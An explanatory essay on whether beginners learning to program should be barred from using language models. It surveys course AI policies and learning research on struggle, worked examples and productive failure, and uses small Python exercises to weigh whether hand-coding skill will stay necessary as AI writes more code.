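# Should beginners be barred from using language models while learning to program, and how would such a rule work?

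## What a ban on language models for beginners would cover

Language models are AI systems that produce text, including working computer programs, in response to written requests. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write, explain and repair code, including solutions to the exercises that universities set in a first programming course (CS1 in the research literature). Some teachers and employers have concluded that people learning to program should work without these tools until they know the fundamentals. They argue that beginners build the skill by writing code themselves and lose that practice when a tool writes it for them.

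Proposed limits vary in strictness. In *Junior Coders*, canro91 (2025), a blogger who advises new programmers, tells them not to generate code with AI until they are comfortable coding alone. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026), a university teacher's account of redesigning a course, ties the limit to the introductory course, because students who have AI write their first loops hand over what the course teaches. Mawhorter (2025), who teaches programming labs at Wellesley College, takes the strictest of the three positions in *Why the Computer Science Curriculum Shouldn't Include Vibe Coding*, arguing that AI would help students finish a more demanding project than they could without it only in the final year of a degree at the earliest, and realistically perhaps never. That estimate rested partly on the bugs that assistants would leave in student projects, and this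 part of the argument has weakened as the tools have improved.

### One exercise, by hand and by machine

Take an exercise from the first weeks of a course: write a function that receives a list of numbers and returns the second largest. A beginner working by hand, in the language Python, might get this far:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    largest = 0
    second = 0
    for n in numbers:
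        if n > largest:
            second = largest
            largest = n
    return second
```

The function goes through the list and stores the largest number so far. When it finds a larger one, the previous largest becomes the second largest. It correctly returns 7 for the list 4, 7, 9, but wrongly returns 4 for 4, 9, 7.

To find out why, the beginner traces the code, which means writing down what each variable holds after each step. After the 9, `largest` holds 9 and `second` holds 4. The 7 is not bigger than 9, so the loop moves on without comparing it with the 4. Two more lines fix this by storing a number in `second` if it fails the first comparison but is bigger than the current `second`. The repaired function returns 0 for a list of negative numbers, although 0 is not in the list, because both variables started at 0. For 9, 9, 4 it returns 9, so the beginner has to decide whether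 a tie for first place counts as second.

A chat assistant, given the same exercise, returns a finished function and an explanation. The function may well be a single line, `return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]`, which drops duplicates, sorts the remaining numbers and picks the second from the end. It works for any list with at least two different numbers. But it uses features that a student in the first month may never have seen, and it makes 4 the answer for 9, 9, 4 before the student has noticed that duplicates raise a question. The student still has to move the code into the file. In what Microsoft's *Get started with GitHub Copilot agent mode* calls "ask" mode, the assistant doesn't change the file until the user clicks a button or pastes the code in. A student who words the request differently can get an explanation of why the 7 went missing and still have to fix the code.

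AI autocomplete suggests code without the programmer asking for it. Code editors have long completed names as a programmer types them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) illustrates the difference with a function that adds two numbers. Ordinary autocomplete fills in the rest of the function's name, while the AI version proposes the line that does the adding. VS Code, a widely used editor, introduces the AI feature with a function that sums a list, which is an exercise for a first programming course. The user types a comment and the function's name, waits for the body to appear in dimmed text, and presses Tab to accept it. In *To Police or to Guide*, Gu, Santo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 computer science instructors in the United States, one of whom has students switch off the AI in Google Colab, an online programming environment,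 because it offers them the answer unprompted.

Coding agents take over the most work from a student. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools to edit files and run programs. VS Code's *Understand AI agents* gives the example of a request to add a check to a web form. The agent finds the form, reads the related code and tests, edits the code, adds or changes tests, and runs them. If a test fails, it diagnoses the fault and tries again. When a student types "finish exercise 4", asking for one function, the agent will also do the testing, tracing and repairs, which would otherwise take a beginner most of the time. Telling the agent to explain and not change anything steers the model, but according to VS Code it doesn't remove any of the agent's tools or permissions.

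### Novices, delegation and how to measure a loss

A beginner is someone who cannot yet write, read and debug short programs without help. An engineer with ten years' experience who is learning a new library is not a beginner, so the argument for a ban does not apply to them. The fundamentals are using variables, conditions, loops and functions, tracing what code does, and finding errors.

Delegation means asking the model to produce the solution rather than explain something. It is a form of cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), a psychology review, defines the term more broadly as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. Its examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. By that definition, a beginner who writes the values of variables on paper is also offloading,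 and nobody proposes to ban that. The dispute is over which mental work beginners can hand over and still learn to program.

Measuring what learners have retained requires a test they take without AI. Marks for the original exercise aren't enough, because they reflect both the learner's work and the tool's. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an experiment with coding agents, tested users in two ways. They answered questions about the program they had just made, and then had to extend it without the agent.

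Researchers report the results of such tests as effect sizes, so that they can compare studies that used different tests. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Suppose students who practised without AI average 68 on an unaided test, students who practised with it average 62, and the standard deviation is 15:

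effect size = (68 − 62) / 15 = 0.4

If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a student picked at random from the group without AI would outscore one from the group with AI about 61% of the time. Many students with AI would still do better than many without it.

Whether an effect of 0.4 is large depends on the benchmark. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one, values that *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls arbitrary. They are too high for education. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, proposed benchmarks based on actual trials. According to the Center for Global Development's *How Big Are the Impacts of International Education Interventions?*, the median randomised trial in high-income countries raised learning by 0.10 SD, and anything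 above 0.20 counts as large. The Center's own review of trials in poorer countries found the same median. It also found that the smallest quarter of studies reported effects almost three times as big as the largest quarter did, so a large effect from a small experiment deserves some suspicion.

### What a rule has to settle

A rule of "no AI for beginners" leaves most of the decisions open, and institutions tend to pass them to the individual teacher. In *Silent on Code?*, Ho, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public AI guidance of 27 Canadian polytechnics and research universities. At 8 of the 13 polytechnics and 4 of the 14 universities, students may not use AI by default unless the instructor permits it. Twelve institutions mention code somewhere in their guidance, but none names an AI coding assistant. An AI system classified the guidance under the researchers' direction, so the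 counts may be slightly off, and departments may have their own rules that the review did not cover. Still, a teacher who wants to know whether Copilot's dimmed inline suggestions count as AI use will rarely find the answer in the institution's policy.

Whoever writes the ban must first decide whom it covers. Most rules apply to a course and use enrolment as a rough proxy for being a beginner. At the University of Michigan, EECS 183's *Syllabus* assumes no programming experience and suggests that students with a lot of it try to test into the next course. They are welcome to stay, but the beginners' rule then applies to them too. A course rule also doesn't cover beginners who are learning alone or on the job.

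A ban would also have to specify which tools it covers. EECS 183 counts chatbots, code generators and AI autocompletion as AI, and makes no exception for the university's own chatbot. BYU's *AI Policy*, written for a networking course and not for beginners, lets students use autocomplete but not paste in AI code or let an agent write it. That rule would still allow beginners a great deal of help, since autocomplete can supply the whole body of a short function. Search engines are even harder to classify. CS50's *Academic Honesty*, the policy for Harvard's introductory course, lets students use the web for references and for help with technical difficulties, but not for outright solutions. However, a search engine that shows an AI answer above its results can give a solution to a student who only wanted to know what an error message meant.

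A rule can also restrict how students use language models without banning the tools themselves. The policy for *CSE 110*, a beginners' course at Brigham Young University's Idaho campus, forbids students to generate any code for their projects and tells them to type every word themselves. It also strongly encourages them to ask AI about concepts, request practice problems and get feedback on a finished program, and it supplies a prompt that tells the model to act as a tutor. Ho and colleagues offer looser sample wording that allows code completion and explanation in labs but forbids complete solutions to graded work.

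Help with fixing errors falls between writing code and explaining it. An assistant that tells a beginner the loop never compares the 7 with `second` has explained the bug and nearly written the missing lines. One instructor interviewed by Gu and colleagues handles this by teaching students a prompt that tells the model not to say what is wrong, but only to ask questions that help them look for the error.

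The limit also needs an end. It can be a date, as at BYU-Idaho, where students do all foundational work themselves for the first two semesters. It can also be the end of a course. The teacher in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* bars AI from introductory programming, allows it on projects in the later data-structures course, and requires it in a course on AI itself. Or it can be a passed test, which tracks students' skill most closely but takes the most work to run. The popular version of the rule, that people should wait until they feel comfortable, relies on learners' own judgment, which may be poor. Five of the 13 instructors told Gu and colleagues that some students wrongly believe they have mastered material, and these instructors partly blamed AI.

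Finally, the setting determines who can check whether beginners follow the ban. A teacher sees the file that a student hands in, and an invigilator sees the student at work. At a company, a colleague may read the code before it goes into the product, but a person learning at home has nobody to check their work.

### The main forms of rule

Boise State University's *An approach to discussing AI in your department* (2026) describes five settings for AI use, from none to full integration, and the university's computer science department matches individual courses to them. Rules elsewhere fall within much the same range. Among the entries below, *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) reports on a first course that let students use AI freely and then interviewed them about their code. BYU-Idaho's *CSE 340* is the policy for a later course, in which students may generate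 their projects with AI but should understand every line they submit.

| Form of rule | What a learner may do with the second-largest exercise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban until a milestone | Write, test and repair the function with no AI | The introductory course in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* |
| Ban on code generation only | Ask how loops work, then type the function unaided | CSE 110 at BYU-Idaho |
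| Hint-only tools | Ask the course's own assistant, which gives hints and explanations but no finished solution | CS50, which forbids ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini |
| Free use with supervised tests | Use any tool at home, then explain or rewrite the function under observation | *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* |
| Free use | Have an agent write the function and hand it in | CSE 340 at BYU-Idaho, for students past the fundamentals |

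Courses mix these forms. Boise State University's committee discourages AI in some lower-level courses but considers preventing its use "a losing battle", so it wants at least half of all points in those courses to come from paper or proctored quizzes and exams.

### Learning, grades and software

People who favour a limit may have different aims. One is to protect learning. Students in EECS 183 are told that they are meant to struggle with the logic because that is how they learn. This aim doesn't depend on marks, and it applies equally to someone working through a free tutorial at home.

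Another aim is to keep grades fair. If one student spends an evening on the exercise and another pastes it into a chatbot, the teacher may receive two equally good functions and have no way of telling which student can program. Gu and colleagues distinguish "learning harms" from "assessment harms". The instructors they interviewed described more learning harms but wrote rules mostly against assessment harms, because they controlled exams and grading weights. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the distinction matters for any ban. A paper exam can restore trust in the grade but come too late to help a student who delegated every exercise in the term. Boise State's committee hopes the exam will discourage delegation from the first week by making it a poor strategy. Gu and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since students who want the grade may still not know a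 better way to study. Hint-only tools may help a student learn, but they cannot make the grade trustworthy if the student can also use ChatGPT.

The third aim, which is behind some of the limits employers set, is to protect the quality of software at work. BYU-Idaho warns students that committing code they do not understand may put bugs and security holes into their employer's product. An experienced programmer in a hurry can do the same, so this is a reason to check everyone's code. If a company reviews and tests everything before release, a new hire could delegate work to a language model all day without harming the product, but might learn very little.

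## What learning research says about struggling before getting help

For decades before language models could write code, psychologists compared people who work out an answer with people who read it. In many of their experiments, people learned more by working out the answer, so supporters of a ban for beginners can fairly cite them. Other researchers, also drawing on experiments, argue that beginners learn more when someone first shows them what to do.

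### Why harder practice can help

Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, distinguish performance (how well people do while practising) from learning (what they keep). In their theory, anything in memory has a retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind now, and a storage strength, which is how firmly it connects to other things the person knows. Performance depends only on retrieval strength. Practice adds a lot of storage strength when people have to recall something half-forgotten, but almost none when the answer is still fresh in their mind. The Bjorks therefore recommend "desirable difficulties", such as spreading sessions out and mixing topics, which slow learners down during practice but help them remember later.

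Rohrer and Taylor (2007) taught people formulas for the volumes of different solids, either one at a time or mixed together. A week later, the mixed group solved 63% of new problems, compared with 20% for the other group.

A related finding, the generation effect, is that people remember what they produce better than what they read. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) gave students cards with one word, the first letter of a second, and a rule connecting the two. If the rule was "synonym", a student who saw "rapid" and "f" would say "fast". Other cards showed both words. In the last of their five experiments, which used rhymes, students recalled 68% of the words they had produced and 61% of those they had read. Each student did both tasks, and Hirshman and Bjork (1988) found that this design exaggerates the effect. But Slamecka and Graf also found an advantage when one group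 produced the words and another read them.

The Bjorks apply the effect to solutions and procedures too, but they are describing ones that learners could have produced themselves. Slamecka and Graf's students already knew the word "fast" and only had to think of it. According to Bjork (2013), in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, a difficulty is undesirable if learners don't know enough to succeed. So the effect seems to bear on a beginner who asks a chatbot for a loop only if that beginner could have written it. A first-week student who has never seen a loop cannot generate one from memory.

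Retrieval practice means recalling material instead of looking at it again. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), 120 undergraduates read two short science passages, then reread one and wrote down what they remembered of the other. Students tested five minutes later recalled more of the passage they had reread, 81% against 75%, but those tested a week later recalled less of it, 42% against 56%. In a second experiment, one group read a passage in four study periods, while another read it in one and then tested themselves three times. The group that only read expected to remember more a week later but remembered less, 40% against 61%.

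These students had read the passage before they tried to recall it, so the experiment supports unaided practice after a lesson but gives no reason to withhold the lesson.

A learner who has a tool produce the answer doesn't practice generating or recalling it. This is the usual worry about cognitive offloading, the subject of Risko and Gilbert's 2016 review. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI. On tests taken without AI, that group scored 0.28 SD higher immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI mainly to explain things and faded for those who had it write the essay. This difference is less certain than the average result, because students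 chose how to use AI and only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, relied on it mainly for writing. The average result goes against the idea that access to AI always reduces learning, but it comes from a single short session on topics such as gene editing, not from months of building a skill.

### Failing first, then being taught

The closest theory to "struggle first" is productive failure, developed by the learning scientist Manu Kapur. Students try a problem before being taught how to solve it, usually fail, and then get a lesson on it. Kapur and Bielaczyc (2011), in *Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure*, tested this with two classes of 14- and 15-year-olds in Singapore, 74 students in total, who spent four lessons on how to measure the spread of a set of numbers. In one class, the teacher explained the standard deviation, worked through problems and then set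 some for practice. The other class spent the first two lessons in groups of three, without help, inventing ways to decide which of three footballers scored most consistently. Each group came up with about seven ideas, but none found the standard formula. The teacher then compared their ideas and taught the formula in the remaining two lessons.

Afterwards both classes calculated standard deviations equally well, averaging 8.7 out of 10. On questions where they had to judge flawed measures of spread, the students who had struggled first averaged 6.12 and the others 3.01. Kapur and Bielaczyc argue that the attempts made students draw on what they already knew, such as averages and graphs, and showed them what a good answer has to do. A group that adds up the yearly changes in a player's goals may notice that rises and falls cancel out, and so understand why the teacher later squares the differences.

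The gap in understanding is about 1.4 SD, which is very large for education, but it comes from comparing just two classes. It shrank when the teacher of another class explained the important features of the formula one by one. Students who had struggled first then averaged 4.44, against 3.55 for those who had not, so much of the original gap may have come from what the first lecture left out. A third comparison is the closest these experiments come to the difference between writing code and reading an assistant's code. One class invented its own measures while another studied and ranked attempts by earlier students, with help whenever something was unclear. The class that invented measures again did better on the same kind of question, 4.77 against 3.44.

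Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, report a larger analysis, co-authored by Kapur, of 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants. Struggling before the lesson raised understanding and the ability to handle new problems by 0.36 SD on average, well above the 0.20 that counts as large for an educational trial. It gave no advantage in carrying out procedures, such as manipulating algebraic variables. Kapur and Roll advise teachers to save the method for three to five key ideas a semester.

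A first programming course teaches both concepts and procedures. Students need to understand why a variable keeps its value from one pass of a loop to the next, which is a concept, and an early failed attempt may well help them grasp it. They also need to learn to write the loop quickly and without mistakes. That is closer to a procedure, and the research on productive failure gives no reason to delay explaining it.

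### Why beginners may need to be shown

Cognitive load theory, associated with the psychologist John Sweller, starts from the idea that working memory can hold only a little new information at once. Beginners who search for a solution fill it with guesses and half-remembered rules. They may find something that works but have no capacity left to notice the pattern that would solve the next problem. A worked example, a problem set out with its full solution, removes the search so that the learner can concentrate on the steps. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), whom Kapur and Bielaczyc quote, concluded from controlled experiments that with new information "learners should be explicitly shown what to do and how to do it".

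Klahr and Nigam (2004) ran one of the best-known experiments supporting direct teaching. As Kapur and Bielaczyc describe it, a teacher showed some students how to design a fair scientific test, in which only one thing changes at a time, while others had to discover the principle alone. The taught students did better at designing tests and at judging the design of other experiments. Kapur and Bielaczyc object that the other students never got a lesson, so the experiment cannot show whether struggling first would have made a lesson more effective.

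They also dispute what the limits of working memory imply. Those limits apply to new information and largely disappear when people work with things they know well. A problem that draws on familiar ideas may therefore overload a beginner less than its difficulty suggests. The disagreement is partly about how much useful knowledge beginners bring. Teenagers have an intuitive idea of what makes a footballer consistent. Beginning programmers likewise know what it means to repeat an action, but they have no intuition about where colons go in Python.

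Examples become less useful as people improve. Someone who can already write a loop learns little from reading another one, and may learn less than by writing it, because the explanation takes up attention without adding anything. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect, but it does not appear in every study. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* (2014) compared four kinds of practice material, including worked examples and examples with mistakes for students to find and fix. Worked examples took students the least time and mental effort, but which material suited students did not clearly depend on their prior knowledge.

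Scaffolding is a way of teaching based on the same idea. The term goes back to Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976). Azimi (2026), in *AI Literacy Over Tool Design*, summarizes the theory as saying that beginners learn more from structured help that the teacher gradually withdraws than from unlimited help. A programming teacher might write a whole loop, then leave one line blank in the next exercise, and later give only a sentence describing what the loop should do. In a pilot with 33 students, however, Azimi found no learning advantage for a software coach that gave only hints.

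### A loop that stops one step early

Koedinger and Aleven, who study tutoring software, call the problem of when to give help and when to withhold it the "assistance dilemma". According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a research centre's summary of the problem, neither side will turn out to be right in general. The best amount of help depends on what the lesson is for and on what the student already knows. A common beginner's mistake shows what that means in practice. This function should add the whole numbers from 1 to `n`:

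```python
def sum_to(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        total = total + i
    return total
```

For 5 it should return 15, but it returns 10. A beginner who traces it gets this:

| Pass through the loop | `i` | `total` after the addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 |

There is no fifth pass, so the 5 never gets added. The student has learned that `range(1, n)` stops before `n` and that changing it to `range(1, n + 1)` fixes the function. They have also practised following a program step by step, which will help with mistakes unrelated to `range`. Making and fixing errors may be a large part of what people gain by working without AI, and in Shen and Tamkin's 2026 experiment, the programmers without AI ran into more errors.

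Tracing only works if the student knows how to do it. A student who assumes that `range(1, 5)` includes the 5 will write a fifth row in the table, get 15, and conclude that the computer is wrong. Another may spend an hour rewriting `total = total + i`, which was already correct. Cognitive load theory predicts that the student will learn very little in that hour, and Bjork would call the difficulty undesirable.

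An explained fix states that `range` leaves out its second number, so the loop needs `n + 1`. This is an efficient lesson for a student who didn't know the rule, since it is a convention of the language that nobody could work out by thinking about addition. But the student may not remember it next week. Going by Roediger and Karpicke's results, the student should close the explanation and write a similar loop from memory, preferably a day or two later. A student who could have found the mistake in five minutes loses more by reading the explanation, because it replaces that search.

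A student can paste in the corrected function and get 15 without knowing what changed. Suppose they notice the `+ 1` and take it as a general fix for loops that seem too short. The next exercise is to print every item in a list called `items`, for which `range(len(items))` is correct because Python numbers the items from 0. Adding 1 there makes the program crash when it tries to print an item that doesn't exist. A student who traced the first loop can trace this one too, and one who read the explanation at least knows that `range` stops before its last number, but the student who pasted the fix knows only to add 1, which doesn't work here.

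Neither cognitive load theory nor the Bjorks' research supports pasting in code from a language model. A worked example helps because the learner studies its steps, and teachers usually follow it with a similar problem for the learner to solve. Working code can serve as an example only if the student reads and understands it, which is unlikely with a one-line answer full of unfamiliar features.

As a middle option, a teacher could ask the student to print `i` on each pass and see where it stops. This hint points the student to the evidence but leaves them to draw the conclusion. It is a sensible compromise, but research on productive failure supports it less than one might expect. *Learning from Productive Failure* (Kapur, 2015) describes a study of 109 students in three classes, one of which got hints and prompts while struggling with a new problem. The class that struggled without hints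 did better on the later test. Loibl and Rummel (2013) found no significant difference in a similar comparison, even though hints had improved the students' attempts. In both studies, all the students then got a lesson, which would have cleared up whatever the unaided students had missed. A beginner stuck on homework may have no lesson coming, and a hint could then be what lets them finish instead of giving up.

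### From an unaided attempt to a ban lasting months

In Kapur and Bielaczyc's experiments, students struggled for two 55-minute lessons before a teacher explained the solution. Kapur and Roll stress that the method works only when instruction follows. A course that bans AI can still provide that instruction through lectures, worked examples and staff who answer questions, but a person learning alone from a free tutorial may have nobody to explain what went wrong. Without AI, that person could end up much like Klahr and Nigam's students who had to discover everything by themselves and learned less. A ban could therefore help students in a well-staffed course but harm people learning alone at home.

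A ban that ends at a milestone also reverses the order of scaffolding, since beginners get no AI help while they know least and as much as they like once they need it less. Supporters can answer that the ban removes only one source of help. This is a good answer where teachers have time for every student, but a weaker one in a course where students wait days for a reply. A ban's effect on learning depends on what students turn to instead, which may be a patient teaching assistant or a friend's finished homework.

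These theories give good reasons to stop beginners from having a language model write solutions they could write themselves, but none gives a reason to forbid every use. The case is much weaker for stopping a student who has tried for twenty minutes from asking why `range` leaves out the last number, or from asking for five practice problems. A ban on code generation alone, like the one in BYU-Idaho's first course, fits the research more closely than a full ban does.

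The best argument for going further is that learners are poor judges of their own learning. Roediger and Karpicke's students expected rereading to help them most, though it left them remembering the least after a week. Bjork and Bjork describe the same error in people learning keystroke patterns, where those who practised one pattern at a time were far too confident about the next day's test. A beginner who reads a clear explanation of a loop may likewise feel that they could have written the loop themselves. The same chat window offers explanations and finished code, so a student who means to ask only for explanations has to resist asking for code every time an exercise gets annoying. If most beginners give in, they could learn more under a full ban than under a rule that permits only the useful kinds of help, even though the ban would forbid some help that would have benefited them.

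Experiments with word pairs and footballers cannot show how often beginners give in. Finding out would require comparing real beginners over a term or more, some under a full ban and some allowed explanations but no code. Both groups would need the same teaching, and researchers would have to check who kept to the rule. The unaided test would have to come weeks after the last exercise, since the students who reread in Roediger and Karpicke's study were ahead when tested after five minutes. It would also have to measure writing code separately from explaining it, because struggling first improved students' understanding in Kapur and Roll's analysis but left their fluency unchanged.

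## Whether programmers still need to write code themselves

A ban deprives beginners of help and often slows them down, so it makes sense only if the coding skill it protects will be useful to them later. It may not be, because programmers at some leading software companies now write little of their code by hand.

### How much code AI writes, and what people still do

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, Google puts AI's share of its new code at 75%, up from 25% in October 2024. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, Nolan (2026) describes engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI who have stopped writing code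 themselves.

All three companies sell AI coding tools, and nobody has measured the share of code that AI generates across the whole industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That estimate is a year old and probably too low now.

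Anthropic's engineers mostly direct Claude and review its work. The company says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, and illustrates this with the stages of an engineer's career. A manager might ask a new engineer to fix a broken export button and a more experienced one to find out why a network slows down under heavy load, while the most senior people decide what to build next. Claude can now do much of the work below the senior level. The work left for people is what they used to take on late in their careers, which is awkward for beginners, especially as entry-level hiring has already dropped.

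Reviewing code takes up more and more of programmers' time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents led people to produce more code, but finished software didn't increase to match, because reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 45% of 377 surveyed engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey, so the bottleneck figure deserves some caution.

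### The argument from supervision

The usual defence of learning to code by hand starts from this review work:

1. Someone has to judge whether AI-written code is right.
2. To judge it, they must be able to read code, find faults and understand the concepts behind it.
3. People learn to do this by writing code.

One view is that beginners should write code even if they will rarely do so at work. Mawhorter argues that core knowledge has become more urgent because employers will expect graduates to fix AI's bugs, whereas students can learn prompting on their own. Dave Thomas, in *Should People Learning to Code Use AI?*, writes that experienced developers all tell him they have to monitor and steer the AI, which requires a sense of how the program should turn out.

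People still have to judge the code, though AI is taking over part of that work. In Kerner's survey, 47% said their organisations have coding agents review their own code. Anthropic has Claude review every proposed change, and calculated that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Very good engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the result is little evidence that people are safer reviewers, but the AI would still have missed about two thirds of them.

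Not everyone who makes software has to supervise it at this level. Thomas tells people who only want a first version of an app to let AI write it, and recommends that those who want a career learn the basics.

Reading code can reveal errors that testing misses. For example, the one-line answer to the second-largest exercise, `return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]`, returns 7 for the list 4, 9, 7, which could satisfy someone who knows no Python. But it crashes on the list 5, 5, because `set` drops the duplicate and leaves no second number to pick. A person who can read the line may notice this problem, while someone who can only test it has to think of the right list. An agent could write that test too, but somebody must still decide what the function should do when all the numbers are equal, which takes an understanding of the problem more than of Python.

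Some evidence suggests that knowing how to program helps people understand what an agent has written. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, 54 computing students took a quiz on web programming before building a small game. Among those with a coding agent, weaker and stronger students produced about equally accurate games, but the stronger ones understood their code better afterwards. The practical benefit is less clear, because their background did not predict how well they could then extend the game without the agent. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and Haque (2025) found that, after writing, participants who understood more of the code went back to look at it 4.7 times more often than the others. Checking the code may have helped them understand it, or they may have checked it because they already knew what to look for.

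### Can people learn to read code without writing it?

The claim that people learn to read and debug by writing is the weakest part of the argument. Traditional courses had students write plenty of code, and many still could not read it. *Comprehension First* (Nelson, Xie and Ko, 2017) cites two large multinational studies in which more than 60% of students gave wrong answers about what basic programs do. Mawhorter himself says that many fourth-year students struggle to understand moderately complex code they wrote. Writing code is evidently not enough to teach these skills, but this evidence does not show whether it is necessary.

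Nelson and colleagues tested this with students starting a first programming course. For four hours and twenty minutes, one group wrote no code and used a tutorial that steps through finished programs one instruction at a time and asks what the computer has stored. The other group used Codecademy, a website where learners type code from the start. On a 27-question test, the reading group gained 3.89 points and the writing group 2.42. With only 37 students, the difference could easily be chance, and the reading group had started lower, so it had more room to improve. On the course's midterm, which the researchers used to measure writing skill, the groups averaged 77 and 76. Both groups had been writing code in class by then, so the midterm doesn't measure what reading alone would have achieved.

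In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Online Learning Approaches on CS1 Learning Outcomes*, Lee and Ko (2015) randomly assigned 60 adults with no programming experience to take a Codecademy course, play a game in which they repaired a robot's faulty programs, or write their own programs from scratch in the game's editor.

| Activity | Median score before, out of 24 | Median score after | Median time spent |
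|---|---|---|---|
| Codecademy course | 5 | 12 | 9.25 hours |
| Debugging game | 5 | 10 | 4.76 hours |
| Writing from scratch | 5.5 | 5 | 1.94 hours |

The final scores for the course and the game did not differ significantly, although the game took about half as long. The people writing code from scratch showed no measurable learning, but they had no set lessons and gave up sooner. Their result suggests that beginners may learn little when left to write code without guidance, which is roughly the situation a ban would create for someone with no teacher. The test was multiple choice, so it did not measure whether the players could write a program of their own.

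To find out whether students learn to trace, explain or write code first, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*, repeated a well-known analysis of 38 students' exam marks, this time with more than 600 students. Students who traced and explained code well also tended to write it well, but several different orderings of the skills fitted the marks. They concluded that such data cannot show teachers what to teach first. They also describe an experiment by Kumar (2013) in which students wrote code better, especially its syntax, after practising tracing. This suggests that practice in reading code can help with writing it, the reverse of what the supervision argument assumes.

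Lessons specifically on debugging seem to help. *Context-Specific Instruction* (2025) cites a school study in which pupils who had explicit debugging lessons improved more than a control group. Teachers can also use AI to supply code with deliberate bugs. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students who worked with such code reported that they had practised reading, tracing and repairing programs. But about 64% agreed that they understand code they have written themselves better than AI-generated code, and fewer than 6% disagreed. That is a good reason for programmers to write code themselves when they have to understand it well, but it doesn't show that writing code makes them better at reading other people's.

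None of these studies tested the argument fully by keeping beginners from writing code for a whole course and then having them review realistic software. The limited evidence suggests that beginners can begin learning to read and debug code without writing programs from scratch, but they have to do the reading and debugging themselves. A chatbot can trace a loop or find a bug as easily as it can write code, so a teacher who replaces writing exercises with debugging exercises has the same reason to keep AI out of them.

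### Earlier tools that took over the work

Vivek Haldar, in *AI resistance considered harmful (for programmers)*, argues that people who scoff at AI tools are harming new programmers' learning and careers. He compares them to earlier critics of compilers, which spared programmers from writing the processor's instructions one by one, and to later critics of editors that complete code. He gives no examples of such criticism, but the comparison is somewhat persuasive. Most programmers today never look at what a compiler produces, and they build far larger systems than the people who wrote machine instructions by hand. If beginners can skip writing those instructions, perhaps they can skip writing loops too.

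However, a compiler translates an exact text by fixed rules. A C program that finds the second largest number in a list already specifies how to handle ties. An English request for "the second largest number" doesn't, so a language model has to choose, and the user needs to notice the choice. A better model can't remove the ambiguity, but it can ask about ties before it starts or list its assumptions in plain English. The user could then correct it without reading any code.

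Haldar wants learners to have AI explain existing code, review what they have written and suggest five alternatives with their trade-offs. He warns them against taking an answer and moving on. His advice is close in practice to BYU-Idaho's rule for its first course.

Thomas compares programming to arithmetic. He argues that children need arithmetic less to work out twelve divided by three than to sense that the answer is larger than twelve divided by six. They get that feel for numbers from practice, and he thinks programmers get theirs from making mistakes. He has no data on this, but researchers have studied calculators in schools for decades. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies and found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally improved average pupils' pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back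 basic skills. Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies and found that pupils' skills improved when they had calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests excluded calculators, results were mixed, but calculator use had not harmed pupils' skills.

These findings count against the general fear that a tool which supplies answers will stop people learning. The fourth-grade result fits the narrower worry about beginners, though a single grade is weak evidence. But a calculator does much less than a language model. A pupil using a calculator on a word problem still has to decide what to multiply, whereas a model can solve the whole problem and show the working. The pupils in Hembree and Dessart's main result also used calculators alongside ordinary lessons, so the result offers little evidence about replacing those lessons. And because a calculator reliably gives the right answer to whatever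 the pupil enters, nobody needs to learn long division to check its answers.

### If the models keep improving

Progress in AI is a more serious problem for the supervision argument than either analogy. Anthropic reports that its best model in early 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later its best model could complete tasks that take 12 hours. By May 2026, Claude was succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended tasks Anthropic's staff set, up from about 26% six months earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude. Many of the staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, and the company expects it to be better within the year. If models can check code better than most people by 2030, when students who start a four-year degree in 2026 will graduate, those graduates may add very little by reading the code themselves.

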